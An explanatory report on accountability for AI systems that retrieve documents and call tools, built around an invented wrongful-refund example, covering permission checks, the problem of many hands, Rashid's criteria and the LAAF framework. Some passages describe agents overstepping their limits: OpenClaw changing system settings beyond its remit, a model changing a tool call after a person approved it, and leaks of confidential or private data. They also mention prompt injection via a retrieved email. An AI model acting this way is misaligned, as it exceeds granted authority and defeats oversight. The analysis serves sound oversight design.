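# Accountability for AI systems that retrieve documents, reason over them and call external tools

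## How these systems work and what accountability requires

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. On its own it can answer a question, but it cannot look anything up or change anything. Developers therefore connect it to search components, which fetch passages from a store of documents, and to tools, which are ordinary programs that check an account, send an email, make a payment or delete a file. A system with all three parts can take a request, find the relevant company policy, work out what the policy implies and act on it in one run, without a person involved between steps.

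Many rules about oversight and accountability assume that software produces only advisory output, which has an effect only if a person reads it and decides to act on it. Whether those rules still work when the software itself acts depends a good deal on what each part of the system does and who runs that part.

This report uses one invented example throughout. A customer of an online shop asks for a refund of 120 dollars, 40 days after delivery. The shop's current policy allows refunds for 30 days, but an outdated page of frequently asked questions (FAQ), which nobody removed from the document store, lists 60 days. The search component ranks the FAQ first, and the system issues the refund.

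### Retrieval

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers using passages that a search component has fetched from a document store. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the technique its name and its basic formula:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} P(z \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, z)$$

Here x is the request, y is a possible answer, z is a passage, and k is the number of passages the search keeps. P(z|x) is the weight the search component gives passage z for request x. P(y|x,z) is the probability that the model writes answer y when its input is the request and that one passage. The formula multiplies these two values for each passage and adds the results.

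The weights depend on how similar each passage is to the question. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and converted each passage, and the question, into a list of numbers. To compare a passage with the question, they multiplied the two lists entry by entry and added up the products. A higher total gave the passage a higher weight.

To illustrate the effect on the refund with made-up numbers, suppose the search keeps two passages and gives the FAQ a weight of 0.7 and the current policy 0.3. Given the FAQ, the model writes "eligible" with probability 0.95; given the policy, with probability 0.05. The total is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68, so the likely answer is "eligible". If the weights are swapped, the total falls to 0.32. The model interprets each document correctly in both cases, and the ranking alone decides the outcome. The score doesn't account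 for whether a document is still in force, and an FAQ has an advantage because its author probably phrased it much as customers phrase their questions.

Most deployed systems skip the sum. Minneker (2026) explains in a university lecture, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Tool Use*, that they paste the best k passages one after another into the prompt, the text that the model receives. The shop's model then gets the contradictory FAQ and policy together, with no explicit weights, and its answer may follow either one. Minneker recommends a standing instruction to report conflicts between sources and a label on every passage with its source and date. Either might have saved the shop its 120 dollars, but a developer has to add them. Errors can also arise before any search takes place, as in the lecture's example of software that cuts a contract into passages and splits a sentence just before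 "unless", so that the first half states a liability without its exception.

An operator can change the information a RAG system uses by editing its document store, without retraining the model. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) rightly counts this among the technique's benefits. It also means that an employee who forgets to delete an outdated FAQ from a shop's document store can, in effect, set the shop's refund rule.

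An answer is not always based entirely on the retrieved passages. On one standard set of questions, Lewis and colleagues found that their system correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the correct answer, using what the model had learned in training. The list of passages therefore gives an investigator good evidence of where an answer came from, but not a complete account.

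### From a request to a payment

A tool call is a structured request, written by the model, to run a named function with given arguments. For example, a shop's model might write `issue_refund(order="A-1043", amount=120)`. That line is only text until the runtime executes it. The runtime is the ordinary software around the model, which also holds credentials and enforces permissions.

The refund goes through eight steps.

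1. *Request.* The customer types a message. The runtime places it in the prompt, along with the shop's instructions and a description of each available tool.
2. *Search.* In simple designs the runtime searches on every request. In others the model writes a call to a search tool and the runtime executes it. Here the FAQ comes back above the policy.
3. *Passages in context.* The runtime pastes both passages into the prompt.
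4. *Choice of tool.* The model writes the name of the refund tool, where it could have named a tool that passes the case to an employee.
5. *Arguments.* The model fills in the order number and the amount.
6. *Permission check.* The runtime compares the call with its rules. The shop allows automatic refunds of up to 200 dollars on orders that belong to the customer, and this call meets both conditions.
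7. *Execution.* The runtime runs the payment function with the shop's credentials, and 120 dollars leaves the shop's account.
8. *Result.* The runtime adds the confirmation to the prompt, and the model writes a message telling the customer that the money is on its way.

A longer task repeats much of this cycle many times. The model only chooses the tool, its arguments and the wording of the message, and conventional code does the rest. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". OpenAI's *Function calling* and Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* describe the same process. Microsoft breaks it into six steps, from the definition of the tools to the finished answer, and none is a permission check. A developer who wants one has to write it into the application, between the model's call and the execution.

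*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), a paper that compares such agents with brains, treats this boundary as their defining feature. Permissions, retry rules and stopping rules sit in the runtime, and the model has access to them only if the runtime writes them into the prompt. This matters for the refund because the 30-day rule is one of two passages in the prompt and is absent from the code that checks permissions. That code tests whether the system may pay 120 dollars without testing whether the customer is owed that amount.

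The obvious repair is to make the refund tool reject any order older than 30 days, whatever the model writes. Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026) provide some experimental support for this in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*. They ran agents through simulated customer service at a bank and found that a check attached to the tools stopped unauthorised changes to accounts, while a check on which phase of the conversation the agent had reached did not reliably stop them.

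Lim and colleagues also sort everything an agent can do into three groups: messages to the user; read calls, such as an account lookup, which fetch information; and write calls, which change records, money, files or messages outside the model. In the refund example, the search is a read call, the payment is a write call, and the closing note is a message to the user. The groups are only a rough guide to risk, because a customer may rely on a mistaken message and a read call can bring in a prompt injection. A prompt injection is text in a document or message that the model treats as an instruction although no authorised person gave it. In the EchoLeak case, a retrieved email caused data to leak.

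Separating the model from the deployer's code is a simplification. (The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, here the shop; a provider develops a system or places it on the market.) Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes client tools, which run in the deployer's application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's infrastructure. With server tools, the model provider operates part of the runtime too. In a newer pattern, described in OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, the model writes a short program that makes the tool calls. This leaves fewer natural points to pause and check the system's work, and OpenAI advises developers to use direct calls where the work requires approval.

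### The same error as advice and as payment

The search, the passages and the model's inference stay the same if the shop adds a clerk, but the run now ends with a recommendation on the clerk's screen to refund 120 dollars because the customer is within the 60-day period, with the FAQ given as the source. A clerk who knows that the period is 30 days, or who opens the FAQ and notices that it is three years old, declines the refund. Catching the error takes a minute, and the clerk can also tell someone to delete the FAQ. If the clerk misses the mistake and pays, the shop loses the money, but a manager knows whom to ask about it.

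In the automatic version, the system sends the money before anyone can read anything. To correct the error, the shop has to ask for the money back from a customer who now has its written confirmation. Until somebody finds the FAQ, the system may well pay other customers who write on day 40.

The clerk's version can't fairly be called safe, because a clerk who clears several hundred suggestions an hour, sees only the amount and has a target to meet will approve nearly all of them. The output is formally advisory, since nothing happens without the clerk's click, but in practice the software determines the outcome.

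### What accountability means

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an article about the institutions of the European Union, is the standard source for defining accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be an individual or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, an auditor, a court, a parliament or a journalist. This definition is more useful here than the looser sense of good conduct or openness in which the word is often used.

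Under Bovens's definition, publishing information is not enough for accountability, because nobody in particular has to examine it. Consulting people beforehand does not count either, because the actor answers after the fact, although the prospect of having to answer affects what people do earlier. Scholars have disputed whether the definition should include consequences. Bovens includes them because, he argues, the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from only supplying information. He uses the milder word "consequences" to cover ombudsmen, who often cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later treatment, keeps the same elements and groups them into three steps: explanation, then debate and judgement, then consequences.

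In the refund example, the accountable actor has to be a person or a company, because a fine or a dismissal means nothing to the model. An auditor could ask the model why it called the refund tool and would get a fluent answer, but *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that such rationales can be plausible stories composed afterwards, with no reliable link to the computation that produced the output. A sounder explanation rests on provenance, a record of where a piece of text or data came from and how it reached the output or tool call. For the shop, that means the passages in the prompt, the exact call, and the rule that allowed it. If the runtime kept no such record, the shop could explain little, even if it wanted to.

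### Many hands

Then there is the matter of which person or company should answer. At least six parties contributed to the payment.

| Contributor | Part in the payment | What could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Document owner | Left the outdated FAQ in the store | Deleting it or marking it as expired |
| Search operator | Ranked passages by similarity alone | Filtering out superseded documents |
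| Model provider | Supplied a model that followed the FAQ over the policy | Training the model to flag contradictions |
| Tool owner | Built a refund function that needs only an order and an amount | Rejecting orders older than 30 days |
| Deployer | Connected the parts, set the 200-dollar limit, asked for no approval | Testing with old documents, or requiring approval |
| User | Asked for the refund | Very little |

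This difficulty is known as the problem of many hands. Thompson (1980) described it in government, where so many officials contribute in so many ways to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible.

Bovens lists four ways a forum can assign responsibility. It can treat the organisation as a single actor and leave aside who did what inside it. It can hold the head of the organisation responsible and let the head question subordinates. It can hold any member responsible for the whole, which Bovens thinks is defensible only in special circumstances, such as small collegiate bodies. Or it can judge each individual by their own contribution, which he considers morally far more adequate. This last approach also requires the most evidence, and nobody will pay for an inquiry into six contributions when only 120 dollars is at stake.

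All four responses assume that a single organisation runs the system. The shop may own its documents and its refund tool, but it does not employ the people who trained the model, and it may rent its search software from a third company. Treating the shop as a single actor gives outsiders someone to address, but it leaves open how the shop can get an explanation, or any money, from its suppliers.

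Recent papers disagree about who should be responsible for harm involving AI agents. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expects the agent, meaning the software that coordinates the model and tools, to protect the end user from harm and resolve any problems involving third parties. Yet it places final responsibility on the end user for having used the chain of services. Tool suppliers, it notes, usually pass the risk of safe use to the user through their terms and conditions. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that a risk may arise from the interaction of several suppliers' technologies and appear only in use, when the regulated user has had no chance to know of it. It would divide responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm.

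Those criteria suit the refund better. The customer asked a question and had no control over what followed. The case for user responsibility is stronger when the user also sets the system up. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) discusses an agent that works through plugins and external services. In its hypothetical example, a user tells the agent to organise project materials and send an update. The agent retrieves and summarises documents, picks the recipients and sends confidential material to the wrong group. The user wrote a vague instruction and probably granted the access to email as well. Even so, the paper also lists the agent's planning, the retrieval plugin and the system configuration as possible sources of the fault.

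Tool owners are a particular gap in accountability. In the refund example, the tool was the easiest place to stop the error, because a single comparison of dates would have caught it. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that third-party tool suppliers often fall outside the provider roles that the European Union's AI Act regulates. If terms and conditions also pass the risk to others, tool owners may have little reason to prevent harm, even when they are well placed to do so.

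### The person nearest the system

When responsibility for a failure is hard to assign, people tend to blame whoever was closest to it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation, at the operator's expense.

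Her cases involve older machines. During the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they mistakenly shut off pumps that the reactor needed. Within two weeks, a newspaper attributed the accident mainly to human error in a front-page headline.

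On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors and primary control passed to pilots who had spent most of their hours monitoring automation. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot made the right correction, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish relates this to the American aviation rule that the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft, and observes that the industry has distributed control without distributing responsibility to match.

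Elish also describes a case in which the operator was not blamed. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the manufacturer took the blame. The technician had no way to see the malfunction, and the press reported it only after months of inquiry. A slow, careful investigation seems to help operators avoid blame. Elish's evidence is a handful of well-known accidents, and she studies how the press and the public assign blame, not how courts do. She shows that the pattern of blaming operators occurs and suggests when to expect it, but she does not measure how common it is.

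After a run of wrong refunds, the most obvious remedy is for the shop to hire a clerk to approve each payment. A clerk who has six seconds per payment and a screen that shows only the amount will catch few errors, but will appear responsible for every wrong refund that goes through.

### Four assumptions

Rules written for advice tend to rest on four assumptions. The list is this reference's own summary and does not come from any statute or paper.

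1. A person reviews the output before it has any effect.
2. The basis of the output is visible to that person.
3. A bad output can be ignored at no cost.
4. One identifiable person performs the act.

The clerk who had time to open the FAQ met all four conditions. The clerk reviewed the payment before it was made, could open the source with one click, could decline without penalty, and would have released the money personally. In Bovens's terms, a visible basis gives the actor something to explain, and an identifiable person gives the forum someone to question. Review and the freedom to refuse allow a person to judge the action before any harm occurs, whereas accountability alone would come afterwards.

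The automatic refund meets none of these conditions. Nobody reviewed the tool call, and a record of its basis exists only if the runtime logged the retrieved passages. The system made the payment without a person, so by the time anyone learned of the error, it was too late to disregard the system's output.

An assumption can hold in theory but fail in practice, as it does for the clerk with six seconds. A rule can also work even though an assumption behind it has failed. For example, a court that treats the shop as a single actor can order it to pay without finding out which employee left the FAQ in the store. The test for each of the nine cases is therefore which of the four assumptions hold in practice and what, if anything, replaces those that fail. The cases are two academic proposals, four bodies of law or official guidance, one experiment and two incidents.

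## Rashid's account of when an output becomes an action

When the shop's refund system ran without a clerk, a recommendation became a payment, although the documents and the model's reasoning had stayed the same. In *From Recommender to Actor*, published in the philosophy journal *Minds and Machines*, Rashid (2026), a computer scientist at Illinois State University, tries to explain the difference. He argues that tool calling can fuse retrieval, reasoning and action into one process. This challenges existing ideas of responsibility and oversight, which depend on a person having time to hesitate before anything happens.

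*Proof of concept for voice based MRI scanner control* describes a medical prototype that shows how closely retrieval and action can be linked. A doctor gives spoken commands during an image-guided procedure. One component corrects misheard words ("bit sequence" becomes "beat sequence"), another summarises the task so far, and another looks up the most relevant guideline. A master agent then operates the scanner through tools that wrap 22 of the manufacturer's control functions. Because the software picks the guideline after the doctor has spoken, a bad choice could directly affect what the scanner does unless the designers add a confirmation step.

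### The four criteria

Rashid distinguishes epistemic advice, which only informs someone, from performative action, which intervenes in the world. He uses four criteria to determine when an output changes from advice to action, and his companion essay, *When the Machine Starts to Act*, phrases each as a question.

- *Causal efficacy.* Can the system change something outside itself?
- *Autonomy.* Does it choose the means, or does it only follow a precise instruction?
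- *Irreversibility.* Would the consequences be hard to undo?
- *Moral salience.* Is anything of moral weight at stake, such as a person's rights or money, an institution, or the trust that others place in it?

Rashid writes that "if the answer to these questions is yes", the system holds "delegated executable authority". This most naturally means that an output must meet all four criteria, but the wording is informal and could also mean that meeting some criteria strongly makes up for meeting others weakly. The strict reading gives some odd results, as the cases below show.

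None of Rashid's criteria requires a system to have a mind. He says he does not think these systems have become conscious or morally responsible, and he uses "autonomy" only for a system's choice of how to pursue a goal.

### Four outputs

The table applies Rashid's questions, on the strict reading, to four things the shop's system might produce.

| Output | Causal efficacy | Autonomy | Irreversibility | Moral salience | Action? |
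|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft email, not sent | Barely | Yes | No | Little, until someone sends it | No |
| Mistaken refund | Yes | Partly | Fairly | Modest | Yes, narrowly |
| Web search that discloses private data | Depends on the definition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the definition |
| Recommendation that staff always follow | Only through staff | Yes | Yes, once staff act | Yes | No |

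Rashid's criteria work best on the draft email. Under them, saving the draft is not an action, which is right because an employee can read the draft and delete it without harm. A rule that treated every write call as an action would include it, since saving the draft creates a new file in the mailbox.

The refund should be an easy case, but it only just passes Rashid's test for an action. The first difficulty is autonomy. The system had hardly any choice of means, because the customer named the order and asked for the money, and the shop has only one refund tool. But the system did decide whether the shop owed the customer anything. A better test is whether the system decided something a person would otherwise have had to decide.

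Irreversibility is a more problematic criterion. If the shop starts holding every refund for 24 hours so that staff can cancel it, the payment becomes easy to undo, and on the strict reading the same tool call no longer counts as an action. Yet the system still decides who gets paid, and if nobody checks the queue, the refunds go out the next day.

Whether a search counts as an action depends on who writes the query. In the systems that *How AI agents search* describes, the model decides when to search and what to search for, and refines its queries as it goes. Suppose the customer explains that she is late because she was in hospital, and names the illness. If the model then includes her name and illness in a web search about her refund rights, an outside search company receives both. No record at the shop has changed, so if causal efficacy means altering a file or a balance, this serious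 breach of privacy doesn't count as an action under the criteria. *PROVISO* (2026), which proposes a more secure way for agents to select actions, defines external effects more widely, to include transmitting data or exposing information outside the agent. Under that definition the search meets all four criteria, and Rashid's account is better with it.

The same repair does not work for the recommendation that staff always follow. The clerk with six seconds per payment performs the act, so the software's output still counts as advice, even though the customer on day 40 gets the same wrong refund. People may defer to software even without a deadline. *Large language models for promoting physical activity*, a review of research on persuasive chatbots, warns that users who see a model as a coach may trust its authority and follow its advice mindlessly. Advice has perhaps always had more effect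 than the contrast with action implies. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, point out that software that controls what users see is not designed to be neutral about what they then choose.

Rashid could count indirect effects as causal efficacy, but then almost any persuasive sentence would be an action, and the boundary between outputs and actions would be useless. It is more practical to measure how often staff depart from the recommendations, including deliberately wrong ones inserted by a manager. If staff approve all the wrong ones too, the deployer should treat the recommendation as a decision, much as the European Union's highest court treated certain credit scores in its SCHUFA ruling.

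### Three consequences

Rashid expects systems that cross the boundary from output to action to fragment responsibility, weaken oversight and lead people to trust them too much or too little. His argument is conceptual, and other work supports some parts of it better than others.

In his essay, Rashid asks who should answer when an agent deletes the wrong record, and lists the user, the developer, the organisation, the model provider, the person who connected the tool and the person who failed to review the log. An article on AIhub describes a similar "accountability vacuum", which it attributes partly to the fact that no single actor controlled every link in the chain of causes. Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns* reports on a policy brief in which the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists,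 found no case law that settles who is responsible when an agent causes harm.

Most of those contributors were involved before tool calling. When a clerk approved the refund, the decision also depended on a document owner, a search operator and a model provider. Automating the refund removes the clerk, the one contributor whom everybody could name, but it may make the facts easier to establish. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* lists accountability among the benefits of tool use, because it can produce call logs, provenance tags and intermediate results that an auditor can check. A clerk's reason for clicking "approve" usually leaves no trace. Tool calling can therefore leave responsibility more dispersed while improving the evidence, provided that somebody keeps the logs.

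AIhub's article emphasizes that autonomous systems act too fast for people to supervise them. Rashid worries about a more gradual loss of oversight, which is harder to fix. He gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, almost full access to a virtual machine (a simulated computer, isolated from the real one), and later ran OpenClaw on another. He wanted OpenClaw to keep up with news and technology for him, but before long it was diagnosing driver faults and changing system settings. Each step saved him effort and none looked alarming. This is one user's experience, but if people stop pausing to check what the software is doing because it is a nuisance, slowing the software down will not make them start again.

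*Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* warns of "apparent transparency" in systems that show citations or retrieved sources. The shop's FAQ is an example. The link works and the page does give 60 days, so a reader who checks the citation will find it accurate and may trust the wrong answer more than before.

### Three remedies

Rashid presents his remedies as heuristics for design, so they leave most of the engineering open.

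*Epistemic traceability* means that an investigator can reconstruct how an action happened: what the user asked, what information the system retrieved, which tool it selected, what permission it used and what changed. For the refund, the designer would have to save the customer's message, both passages as they read that day, the exact tool call, the 200-dollar rule that allowed it and the payment reference. A link to the FAQ would not be enough, because somebody will delete the page once the error is discovered.

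*Operational reversibility* means being able to pause, interrupt, roll back or correct an action before the harm becomes permanent. The designer has to build an undo function for each write call. Where a call can't be undone, as with email, the designer has to add a delay, and someone has to be watching during it. The web search can't be undone once the query is sent, so the control has to come earlier.

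*Normative containment* means limits on what the system may do even when a user asks for it. The system should ask for confirmation before some actions, refer some to a person with more authority, and refuse others. The designer must decide in advance how to treat each call and enforce those decisions in the runtime. The shop's 200-dollar cap was a form of containment, but it did not encode the 30-day rule.

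*From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) points out that confirmation can also fail because the system may change an action after someone approves it. A clerk might approve 40 dollars for one item, and the model might then change the call to 120 dollars for the whole order. The approval therefore has to apply to the final call and expire if the call or the policy behind it changes.

*Never the Number* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which a component that can make things up may influence which action the system proposes but never which action it executes. Fixed code would turn a confirmed request into exactly one effect, and the system would refuse unsupported requests instead of improvising something close. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and reports no working system. The shop would also lose much of the flexibility that people buy agents for.

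Traceability again lets people see what an output was based on, though usually only after the event. Reversibility makes a bad output easier to correct, and containment restores prior review for the calls that need confirmation. But rules for advice also assume there is an identifiable person to hold responsible, and none of these remedies provides one. The shop could log every refund, hold it for a day and cap it at 200 dollars, and still have nobody who must answer for a wrong one. It would have to name an owner for the refund tool and give that person the power to change its limits. Otherwise people will probably blame whoever clicks "confirm", the pattern Elish described.

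### A threshold or a scale

Autonomy, irreversibility and moral salience all come in degrees, so a single threshold may mislead. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung describes an AI system's agency as a profile over five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the surrounding world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. Such profiles allow comparisons that a yes-or-no test hides. *Agency from a causal perspective* similarly notes that a language model used only by its developers has far less influence than one open to millions of people. A threshold puts a 120-dollar refund in the same class as the loss of an entire archive. It also gives designers a reason to stop just short of it, for instance by adding an unmonitored 24-hour hold on refunds.

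The best reply is that a control needs a cut-off even when the thing it controls is continuous, because the runtime either executes a call or does not. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a better cut-off, using a refund as its example. The model's text "process the refund" is an output and counts only as information. When a planning component adopts that text as its next step, it makes a decision. When the system calls a tool with credentials that can move money, it performs an action. Each of these three events needs its own control. By this standard, the shop's permission check controlled the action, but nothing controlled the decision to rely on an old FAQ.

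This suggests a modest revision of Rashid's account. Causal efficacy, widened to include disclosure, can determine whether an output counts as an action, because an external effect either occurs or does not. The other three criteria can set how strict the control should be, from a log entry for a saved draft to a person's approval for something permanent. The refund with a 24-hour hold would still rightly count as an action, but it would need a lighter check than an immediate refund.

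### Who acts

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, would reject both the threshold and the scale. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute in a particular social setting, not a property that a system has in any amount. People can disagree about it, as in one study the paper cites, where some users of a chatbot saw it as an agent and others did not. Timaite and Castelle also argue that if companies convince the public that their models are agents, the companies can shift accountability from themselves onto opaque neural networks.

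*Behind the Paper*, an essay about a framework for "co-agency" between people and AI, starts from institutions and reaches a similar position. A system's apparent initiative depends on human decisions, institutional goals and technical design, so the essay recommends examining the whole arrangement: where delegation begins, how far it extends, how people continue to supervise it and where accountability remains. The act is also divided within the software, between the model and the runtime. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* treats this boundary as the defining feature of such agents. On this view, asking when the machine acts is the wrong question, and it distracts from the manager who set the limit.

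Rashid can accept nearly all of this, because his question can be about when an effect occurred without any further human choice, rather than about who is to blame. For the refund, the answer is definite, since the effect occurred when the runtime ran the payment function. A forum in Bovens's sense needs such an event before it can ask anyone to explain it, and can then work back to the people who connected the tool and left the FAQ in the store. Designers can also use the answer to decide where to put a check, which they could not do from a description of the whole arrangement alone.

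The objection does succeed against the word "autonomy". AIhub's article warns that explaining a failure by the system's autonomy draws scrutiny away from the human decisions behind every permission boundary and deployment choice. Rashid's criterion makes that explanation more likely unless an investigator also asks who allowed the system to choose.

The objection to Rashid's criteria is strongest where one program advises another. *Recommender Systems Should Now Be Designed Towards Agents* (2026), a position paper that has not been peer reviewed, proposes recommenders whose output goes directly to an agent that can act, instead of to a person. Such a recommender may call no tools, so its output is advice. The agent that receives the list may have been told precisely to carry out the top item, in which case it lacks autonomy in Rashid's sense. Neither program meets his criteria alone, but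 together they could spend money or delete files with no person involved. The criteria give the right answer only if the two programs are first treated as one system.

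## LAAF, an accountability framework for reviewed text

The Layered Accountability Architecture Framework, or LAAF, suits the version of the refund example in which software writes a recommendation and a clerk decides whether to follow it. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) derived the framework from a review of 122 studies and 12 regulatory and standards documents. They define accountability much as Bovens does. Their running examples are a doctor who reads a generated clinical summary, a credit officer who reviews a memo and a civil servant who drafts a policy note.

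The LAAF paper's main criticism of earlier work is that it calls for human oversight without specifying what the person reviews, when, with what information and with what power to overrule the system. LAAF sets out the records and named people a deployer would need to answer those questions.

### The four layers

| Layer | Main records | Who answers for it | Suggested measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model and provenance | Model version, training-data record, known risks | Model provider, and anyone who trained the model further | Completeness of these disclosures |
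| 2. Application logic | Retrieved passages, uncertainty scores, rules for declining to answer | Application developer and deployer | Share of outputs with citations and uncertainty scores |
| 3. Human review | Reviews, overrides, escalation route | Deployer and the reviewing professional | Override rate, review time, reasons for the type of review |
| 4. Governance and redress | Roles, audits, incident reports | Deployer, as an organisation | Incidents closed, audits completed |

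The deployer has the least control over layer 1. A shop that rents its model can pick another supplier or negotiate a contract, but it usually can't make the provider announce a change to the model. Chaturvedi and colleagues believe that accountability fails most often at this boundary, but give no figures. Even good documentation doesn't fully solve the problem, because it describes the model at release, and the deployer may have changed the prompts or the documents since then.

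At layer 2, software compares the claims in a response with reference passages and calculates how well the passages support them. The result is often called a faithfulness score. The software flags the response if

$$g(x,R) < \tau$$

where x is the response, R is the set of passages, g is the score, from 0 to 1, and τ is a threshold. In the paper's example, a clinical answer makes four claims and the guidelines support three of them. The score is 0.75 and the threshold is 0.85, so the answer goes to a reviewer. The deployer sets the threshold by testing on labelled examples and weighing false alarms against missed errors. LAAF also requires a written justification for the value, which is sensible, since whoever picks 0.85 is deciding how much unsupported text the organisation will tolerate.

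Without reference documents, a developer can ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. This won't catch an error that the model makes every time. The faithfulness score can also miss errors, because it depends on the reference documents being right. If the reference is a shop's outdated FAQ, "the refund period is 60 days" would get full marks even though the current policy is 30 days.

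Claim-level provenance, a record of which passage supports each claim, is less developed than the framework's examples suggest. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe a clinical system that gives a citation for every claim. But they say researchers still have to build a structured record of claims, passages and scores, and they found no standard format for one.

Layer 3 covers two main types of review. A person can check each output before anyone uses it, or a supervisor can watch overall figures and step in when something looks wrong. The deployer has to justify its choice, name the people who can override the system and say who handles escalated cases. Chaturvedi and colleagues also distinguish substantive review, in which the reviewer examines the evidence, from ceremonial sign-off. A clerk with six seconds per refund has time for little more than a ceremonial sign-off.

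However, LAAF leaves the criteria for choosing a type of review to future work. Without them, an auditor can establish that nobody reviewed a refund but not whether somebody should have. The suggested measures don't settle this either. For example, a low override rate could mean that the recommendations are good or that the clerk has stopped reading them.

Escalation can start with a single flagged response or with a pattern. The deployer sets limits in advance for how often the system declines to answer, how often reviewers override it, how often retrieval fails and how far its behaviour drifts. When a figure crosses its limit, the matter goes automatically to the layer 3 reviewers. If they can't resolve it, the deployer opens a layer 4 incident. The framework gives no values for these limits.

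The clinical example follows one case through to redress. A doctor asks for a patient's options for blood-thinning drugs. The system cites guidelines but declines to answer about one possible risk, and the doctor overrides an unsupported sentence and records why. An audit later finds that the system repeatedly declines to answer about that risk, so the hospital changes the configuration and gives any affected patient a route to redress through its existing complaints and quality process. A bank customer would similarly rely on consumer-credit rules, and a citizen on administrative appeals. LAAF tells the deployer to provide a route but doesn't specify who pays or how much, and Chaturvedi and colleagues list better redress mechanisms as future work.

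### Evaluation

Nobody has tested LAAF in a real deployment, and Chaturvedi and colleagues do not claim that it works. They compare it with 14 other frameworks and find that only LAAF covers all seven of their criteria. This is weak evidence in its favour, because they chose the criteria, designed the framework around the same gaps and did the scoring themselves, without a second independent rater.

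A proper test would measure whether review improves outputs and whether incidents lead to lasting changes. According to Chaturvedi and colleagues, no instrument for either exists yet. As a simpler start, they suggest taking documented failures and asking which layer would have caught each one. For the clerk's refund, layer 2 would probably have let the recommendation through, since the FAQ supports it. Layer 3 would have caught it only if the clerk had time to open the page.

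They also say that a deployment would count against the framework if it had every record in place and was still unaccountable in a way that LAAF couldn't diagnose. Their example is a dispute about the decision rule itself. A customer who thinks 30 days is unfairly short has a real grievance, and a complete set of records wouldn't address it.

### Why an action needs a different record

LAAF relies on all four assumptions behind rules for advice, with a professional reviewing each text before it has any effect. Chaturvedi and colleagues say that tool-calling systems break this arrangement because they may complete an action before anyone can review it. In their sketch of the changes needed, provenance would have to cover actions as well as text. Layer 3 would need approval in advance and limits on how much the system may do, and layer 4 would need ways to interrupt the system and reverse its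 actions. They leave extending layers 2 to 4 to future work.

The extension is hard because LAAF's basic unit is a claim. Anyone can compare a claim with a passage repeatedly without changing anything. But whether a payment was proper depends on facts that no passage contains, including who authorised it, which credential the runtime used, the exact arguments, and the state of the account before and after.

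The table shows both records for the refund. An asterisk marks a field that a faithfulness score cannot supply.

| Field | LAAF's record of the recommendation | Record of the automatic payment |
|---|---|---|
| Request* | Customer's message, prompt, model version | Same |
| Sources | FAQ and policy, as retrieved | Same |
| Support | "The refund period is 60 days": fully supported by the FAQ | Same |
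| Reviewer* | Clerk's name, decision and reason | None |
| Authority* | Not needed | Rule allowing automatic refunds up to 200 dollars, its version, and the manager who set it |
| Credential* | Not needed | The shop's payment login, and what else it permits |
| Tool and arguments* | Not needed | `issue_refund(order="A-1043", amount=120)`, with the origin of each value |
| State before* | Not needed | Order paid, delivered 40 days ago, no earlier refund |
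| Executions* | Not needed | One |
| State after* | Not needed | 120 dollars sent, payment reference, nothing left to refund |
| Correction* | Clerk rejects the text | Shop cancels the transfer or asks for the money back |

The score is computed from the system's text and the sources, and it supplies only the support field. It could also check a sentence such as "this order has had no refund" against an earlier account lookup. But an employee might have refunded the order by phone after that lookup, so the runtime has to read the order's state again just before it pays.

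Recent technical papers show what the other fields involve. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, recommends recording the tool, its definition, the argument values, the result and whatever later used that result. An argument's name isn't enough, because arguments with the same name can do different things in different tools. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of `query`, which is harmless content in a search tool but may be a command to change data in a database tool. The paper's software traces each value to the user's message or an earlier tool result, and treats a sensitive value as untrusted if its origin is unclear. For the refund, it might correctly trace "120" to the customer, but the shop would still need a rule that the amount must come from the order, not the customer.

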